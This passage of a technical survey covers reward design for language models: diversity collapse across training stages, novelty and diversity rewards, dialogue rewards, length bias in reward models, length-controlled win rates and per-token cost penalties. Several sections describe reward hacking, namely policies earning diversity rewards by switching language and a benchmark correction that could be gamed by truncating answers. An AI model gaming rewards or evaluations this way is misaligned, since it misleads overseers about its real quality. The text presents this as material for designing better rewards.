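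Those models are now old, but *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports similar losses in Olmo 3, an open family whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to copy example replies. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, and the last is reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the untuned model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

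| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while learning to copy the outputs of just two teacher models, and little during reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that relying on so few teachers caused the loss. A designer whose model repeats itself should therefore find out which training stage is responsible before adding a novelty reward at the end. GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model samples, and a model that has already lost its variety samples few different ones.

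Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all replies with the loss among correct ones. On a test of formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct replies. On short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety there was wrong programs. The Think and Instruct models' stories were far more uniform than the untuned model's, but a judge model chose them in more than 97% of comparisons.

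### Other replies to the same prompt

The simplest measures of variety count words. Distinct-$n$ pools the replies in a group and computes

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of unique } n\text{-grams in the group}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the group}}$$

where an $n$-gram is a sequence of $n$ words. (Kim and Seo's repetition penalty is the same ratio within one reply.) Self-BLEU borrows BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. The other replies serve as the references:

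$$\text{self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

A high value means that the replies are alike, so a designer would reward a low one. Embedding distance tries to compare meanings, by averaging the distance between the replies' embeddings $e_i$ over all pairs:

$$D=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

None of these numbers works as a GRPO reward in this form. Each describes the whole group, so every reply would get the same score and the model would learn nothing. The designer has to score each reply's own contribution, such as its average distance from the others or the share of its $n$-grams that no other reply contains.

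Word counts also measure variety in wording, which can differ from variety in substance. "Send the landlord a letter" and "Post the owner a note" give the same advice but share no two-word sequence, so their distinct-2 is 1, the maximum. "Send the landlord a letter before the deadline" and the same sentence with "after" score 0.64, even though they give different advice and following the wrong one could lose the tenant the deposit.

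This also happens at scale. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a length-adjusted version of distinct-$n$ rose from 0.23 for the untuned Olmo model to 0.80 for Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone tracking only distinct-$n$ would have concluded that variety had more than tripled.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a more useful standard, functional equivalence. Two replies count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. They labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by this standard and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100. At that rate, the classifier would mislabel about six of the 28 pairs in a group of eight replies, so a reward based on it is noisy.

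The benchmark counts the equivalence classes among $k$ replies, and combines the count with quality in a second measure:

$$U_k=\frac{n_1u_1+p\,n_2u_2+\dots+p^{k-1}n_ku_k}{1+p+\dots+p^{k-1}}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if reply $i$ differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it doesn't, $u_i$ is its quality score from 1 to 10, and $p$ is the user's patience, meaning the probability that they ask for another reply. The benchmark sets $p$ to 0.8. Three different replies with scores of 9, 8 and 6 have a utility of 7.9. If the second repeats the first, utility drops to 5.3.

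Patience ($p$) is worth estimating before training because, if users nearly always read one reply and leave, $p$ is close to zero and the formula reduces to the quality of the first reply. Variety across samples matters more in brainstorming, where a user may ask for ten ideas, or when thousands of people send similar requests and would otherwise get the same answer.

### Multiplying quality by difference

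At Meta, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, turned functional equivalence into a reward. Their method, DARLING, retrains the classifier to handle longer texts and computes

$$\text{Div}(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)\qquad\qquad r_i=q_i\times\text{Norm}\big(\text{Div}(y_i)\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the quality score and Norm keeps the diversity between 0 and 1. The distance $d$ should be 1 for two different replies and 0 for two equivalent ones. The paper's notation has it backwards: it sets $d$ equal to a classifier that outputs 1 for *equivalent* replies, which would reward copies. The paper's worked figure counts differences, and anyone implementing the method should follow the figure.

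The figure shows four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. Each of the remaining jokes differs from all three others, so its diversity is 1. The quality scores below are invented, and the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, as in DARLING.

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
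|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "bug" joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Second "bug" joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Third joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.075 | +0.075 |
| Fourth joke | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.175 | −0.025 |

Rewarding quality alone makes both "bug" jokes more likely, and after enough training steps the model produces little else. DARLING reinforces only the third joke. The drawback is that the two best jokes become slightly less likely, at least until they are rare enough to count as different again.

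Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, using eight replies per prompt and a reward model to score quality. They measured diversity as the number of different replies out of ten on NoveltyBench, and used GPT-4o as the judge for win rates.

| Training | Different replies | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
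| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| Quality only, no division by standard deviation | 2.28 | 52.6% | 68.1% |
| Quality, with unlikely replies weighted up | 3.53 | 45.6% | 59.5% |
| Quality × share of unique 4-grams | 3.59 | 53.8% | 71.9% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

Quality-only training cost the model more than half its variety, and DARLING kept all of it. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, variety even rose from 2.95 to 4.26. (Adding quality and diversity instead of multiplying them worked about as well.)

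The paper also argues that rewarding diversity improves quality, but the evidence is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. DARLING adds a diversity reward to the quality-only baseline, but it also drops the division by the standard deviation. The third row shows that dropping the division alone accounts for more than half of the gain on AlpacaEval and nearly all of the gain on Arena-Hard. The diversity result also needs a caveat, because the classifier that supplied the reward and the one that scored the test were trained on the same human labels.

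In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from and says they don't need the model's reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, its answers are more varied (Fossil, Coach, and Bellroy twice), but as a side effect, each one includes several lines of reasons that the user had asked it to leave out.

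In the table, the 4-gram version did well on everything except diversity, but it did poorly on competition mathematics. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the policy often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 22.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% with no diversity reward and 26.9% with DARLING, which used a separate classifier for solutions.

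### Questions with one right answer

Rewarding variety is harmful when only one answer is true. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Kenya?" eight times, seven times with Nairobi and once with Mombasa. A reward model gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3. Each correct reply differs from only one of the seven others, so DARLING's formula gives it $0.9\times 1/7=0.13$. The wrong reply differs from all seven others and gets $0.3\times 1=0.30$, so training would make Mombasa more likely.

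DARLING avoided this in mathematics because a program checked the answers and scored wrong ones exactly zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. A learned reward model's scores have no natural zero, so bad replies are not guaranteed to score zero. If their scores are negative, multiplication gives bad replies a higher reward the more they resemble each other.

Measures of variety count mistakes as well as valid alternatives. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model answer school mathematics problems without reasoning first, its accuracy fell and a measure of logical disagreement among its answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87. They attribute the rise to a wider range of wrong answers.

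The simplest safeguard is to reward novelty only on prompts that allow several good answers. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick such prompts from a large set of real conversations, and its choices matched their own labels on 85 of 100 prompts. But many prompts are mixed. The deposit question allows several approaches but has only one correct deadline, so a designer would want to reward a novel approach only when the facts are right.

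### The model's own habits

Comparing replies with one another requires a group. Surprisal needs only one reply and a model to score it:

$$S(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. The score is exact and takes little compute, but the text with the highest surprisal is a random string.

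A surprisal reward also pulls against the KL penalty. Lambert's formula from earlier makes a reply's probability under the best policy proportional to its starting probability $p_0(y)$ times $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reward is quality $q$ plus $\lambda$ times the total surprisal under the starting model, then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{\,(q(y)-\lambda\log p_0(y))/\beta}\;=\;p_0(y)^{\,1-\lambda/\beta}\,e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

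When $\lambda$ is half of $\beta$, a reply that used to be 100 times as likely as another of equal quality becomes only 10 times as likely. When $\lambda$ equals $\beta$, the starting model's probabilities no longer affect the policy. When $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, the policy favours the replies that were least likely under the starting model, nearly all of which are nonsense. Averaging the surprisal over tokens, as most designs do, weakens the effect in long replies without removing it.

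Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, therefore pair surprisal with a second term. Their CoVO score (for "context-based value and originality") asks how easily one could guess the request from the reply:

$$s=\lambda_v\,\frac{\log p(x\mid y)}{|x|}\;-\;\lambda_o\,\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

The first term stands for value and the second is surprisal. A program computes the first by placing a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the reply and measuring how probable the original request is as the answer. For example, if the reply is a sonnet about the sea, the request for a sea sonnet should be easy to guess. The full version also subtracts, at every position, the log probability of the most likely token, so that the two terms are closer in size.

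With equal weights the formula still has a gap, as some invented figures for the deposit question show.

| Reply | Surprisal per token | Log probability of the request, per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual advice | 0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| An unusual but relevant approach | 1.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Random words | 9.0 | −4.0 | +5.0 |

The score ranks the two sensible replies as intended. But an irrelevant reply at worst leaves the request about as hard to guess as it would be with no reply, while surprisal can keep rising. In extreme cases, value therefore can't outweigh surprisal unless the designer caps or reweights one of them.

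The experiments are partly consistent with this worry. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write poems in a requested style and tone. With the plain score, the model stayed close to its old behaviour and produced no garbled poems. When they standardised the two terms separately, which effectively gave originality more weight, the share of clean poems fell to 76% on familiar kinds of requests and 40% on new ones.

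The plain score didn't reliably produce originality either. When each poem was compared with about 84,000 public-domain poems, the longest run of matching tokens on new kinds of request rose from 8 before training to 41 after it. The value term could encourage recitation because a famous poem may be easy to connect with its description. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed, going from 78.0% to 79.0% on the GSM8K test and from 33.6% to 33.4% on the harder MATH test.

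Some researchers do the reverse and reward the model's confidence. This needs no judge model or human labels, and it has helped in mathematics. Wang, Hou and colleagues tried it on writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026). They fine-tuned a specialist model $\pi_s$ on good prose and rewarded each token $y_t$ with its log-probability under that model, $\log\pi_s(y_t)$.

They prove that this reward, on its own, leads to a policy with no variety, a result they call triviality bias. Suppose the specialist continues "Send the landlord a" with "letter" 60% of the time, "message" 30% and "bill" 10%. Sampling in those proportions earns an average reward of −0.90. Always writing "letter" earns −0.51, and no mixture can earn more, because an average can't exceed its largest value. The same holds at every position, so the policy drifts towards the most predictable phrase each time.

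Their correction adds a reward for tokens that the specialist likes more than the general model $\pi_b$ it came from:

$$r_t=\log\pi_s(y_t)+k\,\big(1-\pi_s(y_t)\big)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(y_t)}{\pi_b(y_t)}$$

The middle factor nearly removes the bonus for tokens that were already almost certain. With $k=\lambda=1$, a stock word with probability 0.90 under the specialist and 0.85 under the general model scores −0.10, almost the same as without the bonus. For a word with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, the bonus raises the score from −1.61 to −0.50. The stock word still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 1.5 to 0.4.

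Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these rewards gave the following marks from judge models.

| Training | Long-form writing | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| Then confidence reward | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| Then corrected reward | 86.3 | 67.8 |
| Then the correction alone, without confidence | 76.2 | 60.1 |

The confidence reward improved the writing, so triviality bias limits the gain but doesn't cancel it. The last row is more useful for designing novelty rewards, because it shows that rewarding only the departure from ordinary usage left the model worse than before reinforcement learning, even though the departure was towards good prose. Wang, Hou and colleagues also asked three large models to pick the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The corrected reward ranked 36% of those sentences at the top of their texts, compared with 21% for plain confidence. Both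 figures are modest, and no human readers took part.

### The conversation so far

A chat model can also bore its user by repeating itself from one turn to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) used three rewards to train a small chat system against a simulated partner, and later work has repeatedly used the same kinds of reward.

The first is ease of answering. The system has a list $S$ of dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and gets a higher reward the less likely its own turn $a$ is to provoke one:

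$$r_1=-\,\text{mean}_{s\in S}\left[\frac{\log p(s\mid a)}{|s|}\right]$$

The mean runs over all the responses on the list, and $|s|$ is the number of tokens in response $s$. The second reward, information flow, penalises a turn that resembles the same speaker's previous one. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, writes it as

$$r_2=-\log\,\sigma\big(\cos(h_{i-1},h_i)\big)$$

where $h_{i-1}$ and $h_i$ are the vectors for the two turns and $\sigma$ squeezes the cosine into the range from 0 to 1. Saying the same thing twice earns 0.31, and an unrelated remark earns 0.69. Both rewards would therefore be happy with a non sequitur, and the third exists to counterbalance them. Semantic coherence measures how well the turn and the preceding turns predict each other:

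$$r_3=\frac{\log p(a\mid p_i,q_i)}{|a|}+\frac{\log p_{\text{back}}(q_i\mid a)}{|q_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the last two turns, and $p_{\text{back}}$ comes from a model trained to guess the previous turn from the reply. The final reward is a weighted sum of the three.

The backward half of $r_3$ is the same idea as CoVO's value term. The forward half has the opposite sign, because the 2016 system rewards likely replies and CoVO rewards unlikely ones. The right sign depends on which fault the designer wants to correct. The 2016 system could produce ungrammatical text, so it had to be pushed towards likely replies, but a modern chat model already tends to produce them.

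Later experiments confirm that a reward for new information needs to be balanced by a reward for coherence. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) trained a teaching bot to convey the contents of a document. Rewarding only new information increased how much of the document the bot covered, but made it so much less coherent that it did worse than the baseline. Rewarding only coherence produced conversations that conveyed too little.

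A different approach counts facts instead of comparing vectors. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, wanted a model that interviews people well, so they rewarded each question for the names, places, dates and other entities that the answer brought up for the first time:

$$R_{t+1}=\big|\,\mathcal{E}_{t+1}\setminus\mathcal{E}_{\leq t}\,\big|$$

The reward for a question is the number of entities in the respondent's answer, $\mathcal{E}_{t+1}$, that are not in $\mathcal{E}_{\leq t}$, the set of entities either speaker mentioned earlier. Suppose an adviser asks what happened when the tenant moved out, and the tenant mentions an inspection on 14 March, a Ms Patel and the firm she works for. The reward is 3. It would be 2 if the adviser had already named Ms Patel, because entities the interviewer mentions are added to the set but not rewarded. Later rewards also count towards earlier questions,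 discounted by 10% per step.

The count doesn't measure whether the new facts are useful. It averaged 0.9 per question but reached 223 when a respondent told a very long story. De Lima and Yang also point out that a model could game it by reciting lists of names. They avoided that by computing the reward only on transcripts of 2,281 real interviews, hearings and oral histories, and training the model to imitate the high-scoring questions more strongly. A designer would lose this protection by applying the same count to replies that a policy writes during training.

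One evaluation measured novelty by how far each turn moves from the turns before it, using an average of cosine distances that gives recent turns more weight. Real interviews scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on the field. The same interviews with their turns in random order scored between 0.80 and 0.85. Since shuffling a conversation raises its score, the sensible target is the range for real interviews rather than the maximum.

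The trained models came close to that range, and models that were only told to act as an interviewer fell below it. Human raters ranked them differently. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how well each question moved the conversation forward, they gave the instructed models 4.25, the real interviewers 3.89 and the models trained on the entity reward 3.70. De Lima and Yang suggest that the raters liked longer and more polished questions. They may be right, but the ratings provide no evidence that the entity reward improved on ordinary imitation, which scored 3.65 for progress and did slightly better at probing.

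### A body of text

The fourth comparison is with what people have already written. The basic measure is the share of a reply's $n$-grams that a corpus $C$ does not contain:

$$\text{novelty}_n(y)=\frac{\big|\{g\in\text{n-grams}(y): g\notin C\}\big|}{\big|\text{n-grams}(y)\big|}$$

This measure has the same weaknesses as distinct-$n$. A familiar plot in fresh words scores near 1, as does a page of typing errors. Zhang and colleagues compared three standard overlap and similarity scores with their human labels, and all three diverged from the labels. In some fields, a high score is a bad sign. Sound advice on a deposit, for example, should reuse the official name of the dispute scheme and the wording of the rule. If the legal terms in a reply are all original, the model probably made them up.

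Looking for long copied passages is more defensible, because a run of 40 matching tokens is rarely a coincidence. Franceschelli and Musolesi's longest-match test is therefore a reasonable way to flag possible plagiarism, but that doesn't justify using it to reward originality, since a poem can avoid copying and still be dull.

A corpus can also show how much variation is normal. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human short stories partway through, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*. They had four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue the stories, and compared the continuations with the original endings. Human writers linger on a subject and then jump, so the amount that meaning shifts from one sentence to the next varies. In the continuations of the *New Yorker* stories, this variation was 8% below the human level for the untuned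 model, 15% below after fine-tuning, and 22% below by the last stages. Conflict, surprise and curiosity became rarer, and neutral sentences became more common.

Differences in style between continuations of literary, amateur and workshop stories were also more than 90% smaller than those between the human originals. The researchers prompted the untuned and fine-tuned models differently, so training may not explain all of the change between those two models. A novelty reward that compared one continuation with another might not detect any of this, because stories with different subjects can all have the same even pace.

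### The same plot in different words

Several recent projects have tried to measure variety at the level of plot. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, treat a story as a graph. Characters, places and events are nodes, and links show who did what and what happened next. Names become labels such as "Character1", so that renaming the hero changes nothing. The distance between two stories is the number of additions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one graph into the other, divided by the size of the larger graph:

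$$\text{nGED}(G_A,G_B)=\frac{\text{GED}(G_A,G_B)}{\max(|G_A|,|G_B|)}$$

If one graph has 20 nodes and links in total, the other has 24, and six edits separate them, the distance is 0.25. In practice, a judge model reads all the stories and estimates the distances in a single pass, which takes much less compute than building the graphs and gave comparable results. The score is the judge model's estimate, but it agreed with direct judgements of structural variety better than embedding measures did.

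The plot measure sometimes moves in the opposite direction from the others. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on text that mixed the words of untuned and tuned models. The language of its stories became more varied, with embedding distance rising from 0.25 to 0.39, but their structure became more similar, with plot distance falling from 0.47 to 0.38.

Their own method adds markers to the same kind of text so that the model learns when to switch into a freer style, and it uses no novelty reward. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised plot distance from 0.37 to 0.55, but the relevance score fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also first trains the model further on varied creative writing, then uses reinforcement learning to encourage diversity while keeping the story's core requirements.

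*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, found that diversity in stories' emotional arcs and types of opening collapsed even under training methods designed to preserve it. The preliminary diagnosis is that the quality signal contains implicit preferences, which training exploits and amplifies. If a reward model scores stories that end in reconciliation slightly higher, for example, and the novelty term compares only words or embeddings, the policy can earn both rewards by retelling the same reconciliation story in different words.

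## Measuring and charging for cost

Cost is easier to count than novelty, but a designer has to decide whose cost to count. The provider pays for tokens, computing time and tool calls such as web searches. The user spends time reading, waiting and taking extra turns. Charging the model for one side's costs can raise the other's.

In the deposit example, suppose the tenant reads 240 words a minute, a token averages three-quarters of a word, and each follow-up question takes the tenant a minute.

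| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens until the tenant has a full answer | 700 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Tenant's reading time (minutes) | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Tenant's total time (minutes) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

C has the cheapest first reply but takes the tenant about three times as long as A. B saves the provider 100 tokens compared with A but takes the tenant about 40 seconds longer.

Reasoning models write out their working before the reply, and many products hide it from the user. The provider still pays to generate the hidden tokens, and they delay the reply. At 100 tokens a second, 4,000 hidden tokens add 40 seconds to the user's wait. A designer should therefore log hidden and visible tokens separately.

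Cost can also fall while results get worse. *AT-AT* (2026) rewrote the descriptions that tell AI agents how to use their tools. On ten software-development tasks, tool calls fell from 176 to 133 and the completion rate stayed the same, but the score for the content of the results fell, which a log of only tool calls and completed tasks would have missed.

### Why reward models favour long replies

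Longer answers often contain more information, so annotators have some reason to prefer them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how training turns this mild preference into a strong one. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD).

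To separate length from other improvements, they sorted replies into 20-token bands and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain that remained could not come from a shift to longer replies. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{n}{L}-1\right|$$

where $n$ is the length of the reply and $L$ a target somewhat above the starting length.

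| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training pairs in which the longer reply won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
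| Win rate over the starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The learned reward models were barely more useful than a word count by this test. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those replies were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the trained policy from padding with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive. Kim and Seo's longer runs, described earlier, showed that the benefit of a length reward doesn't last.

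The preference data favoured long replies only slightly, yet the correlations in the second row are strong. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the way reward models learn, since length was easy to learn from data that was otherwise difficult. On most pairs, the reward model never made confident predictions about which reply was better. Where its predictions were confident, the longer reply had usually been preferred, and where they were confident but wrong, the shorter one usually had been.

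Balancing the data so that long and short replies won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed.

### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (2024) tries to remove the length preference inside the reward model. It gives the model two outputs, or heads, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict which reply the annotators chose, as in an ordinary reward model. An additional loss pushes the two apart:

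$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r_Q,n)\big|-\rho(r_L,n)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of replies. The loss is smallest when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score follows it perfectly. Another term keeps the two heads from relying on the same internal features. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only $r_Q$ as the reward.

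On a set of conversations rated by volunteers, ODIN reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained on ODIN's quality head scored better at a given length than policies trained with a flat penalty per token, though fewer runs used the flat penalty. Eight students who compared replies of similar length also preferred those from ODIN.

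The accuracy figure looks less good when split by whether annotators chose the longer or shorter reply. Where they chose the longer one, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. Where they chose the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, so the quality head still got most of those pairs wrong. One possible reason is that ODIN measures correlation across a batch of different prompts. As with the earlier agreement tests, a pooled correlation near zero can hide a length preference among replies to the same prompt.

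Removing the correlation between score and length altogether isn't always right either. In the deposit example, the longest reply is the best one. If thorough replies are better, a score with no correlation to length must undervalue some of them.

### Length-controlled win rates

The same bias affects evaluation. AlpacaEval, the source of some of the win rates in the previous section, has a judge model compare a model's replies with a baseline's on 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote replies of equal length. They fit a regression to the judge's choices:

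$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{models}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\frac{n_m-n_b}{s}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, $s$ the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

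Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes replies that are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.8. The length term is $0.8\times0.76=0.61$, which gives the wordier model a win rate of 65%. Without the term, its win rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise to detailed | Controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
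|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The first row is the result usually quoted, but it is also the most favourable. For Claude 2.1 the gap only shrinks from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 it grows slightly, though it shrinks as a proportion of the score. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since detailed answers can contain information that concise ones leave out. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

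The regression also creates a new way to inflate the score. A developer could cut off the model's answers to questions it handles badly. The failures would then coincide with short replies, so the regression would attribute them to length and the correction would raise the score. Dubois and colleagues limit this by penalising large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

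A designer who trains a policy on a judge model's scores could subtract a fitted length term from each reply's score. The designer would need to refit the term as the policy's replies changed.

### Verbosity in reasoning models

The studies from 2023 and 2024 dealt with replies of a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models write thousands, and the extra length often helps. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a reasoning model, describes replies that grew much longer during reinforcement learning while performance improved. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, found that accuracy on mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the reasoning gave a similar gain.

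Much of the reasoning is still unnecessary. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that on competition mathematics, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B used five to eight times as many tokens as the plain version, even when both were right. Given partial hints from the reasoning version's work, the plain version could solve problems using only about 12% of the tokens.

Several projects have shortened reasoning without an obvious loss in performance. *TACLer* (2026) trained a small reasoning model on a curriculum matched to its abilities, and reports 42.7% shorter reasoning and 11.2% higher accuracy than a model without this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of brevity. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* changed only the reward, and reports much shorter replies with the same or better performance in four settings. Less is known about which steps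 disappear. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) notes that very little work has examined how such training changes the pattern of reasoning.

### A flat price per token

The simplest charge subtracts a fixed price $c$ for each token from the quality score $q$:

$$r=q-c\,n$$

*AutoRule* (2025), for example, subtracts $\tfrac12(n/300)-\tfrac12$ from the reward for a reply of $n$ tokens. A 300-token reply has no penalty, a 600-token reply loses half a point, and an empty reply gains half a point. Under GRPO the constant cancels, which leaves a penalty of one point per 600 tokens.

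Early results with a flat length penalty were poor. Singhal and colleagues scaled their penalty to the spread of the rewards, and training failed to converge on two of their three data sets. On the third, the penalty shortened replies from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons against one trained without the penalty.

GRPO also makes the effect of a length penalty hard to control, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, as with the nearly identical novelty scores earlier. If four correct replies differ only in length, their advantages are the same whether the penalty weight is 0.001 or a thousandth of that. On easy questions, where every reply is correct, even a tiny penalty therefore has the same effect as a large one. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the effect proportional to the penalty weight.

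A fixed per-token penalty can also make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each token subtracts 0.001, then a wrong 50-token reply scores −0.05 and a correct 1,100-token reply scores −0.1. With a penalty of $c$ per token, the wrong reply scores higher whenever the correct one is more than $1/c$ tokens longer, which is 1,000 tokens here.

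A gate repairs this by making the other rewards count only if the answer is correct. Multiplying by correctness is not quite enough, as the third column shows. The reward for a correct answer also needs a floor above zero:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\times\max(0.1,\;1-0.001\,n)$$

| Reply | Flat price | Multiplied by correctness | With a floor as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 50 tokens | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
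| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Correct, 1,100 tokens | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The gate ranks every correct reply above every wrong one, but it doesn't stop the policy from giving up accuracy for brevity. Suppose a policy can answer in 100 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or in 500 tokens and be right 90% of the time. Under the gated reward, the short approach earns $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ on average and the long one $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. With a tenth of the penalty per token, the short approach earns 0.59 and the long one 0.86, so a designer needs a low penalty as well as a gate to favor the more accurate approach.

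### Target lengths

Aggarwal and Welleck let the user set the length. They added an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", with a target $n^*$ chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,|n^*-n|$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.0003, a reply that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3. The charge also applies to replies that are too short, so a model that has solved the problem early earns more if it keeps writing. A second reward treats the target as a maximum:

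$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\times\text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n^*-n)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct reply at the limit earns 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens under it earns 0.8, and one that is 1,000 over earns 0.2. A correct reply that exceeds the limit by more than about 1,670 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong one.

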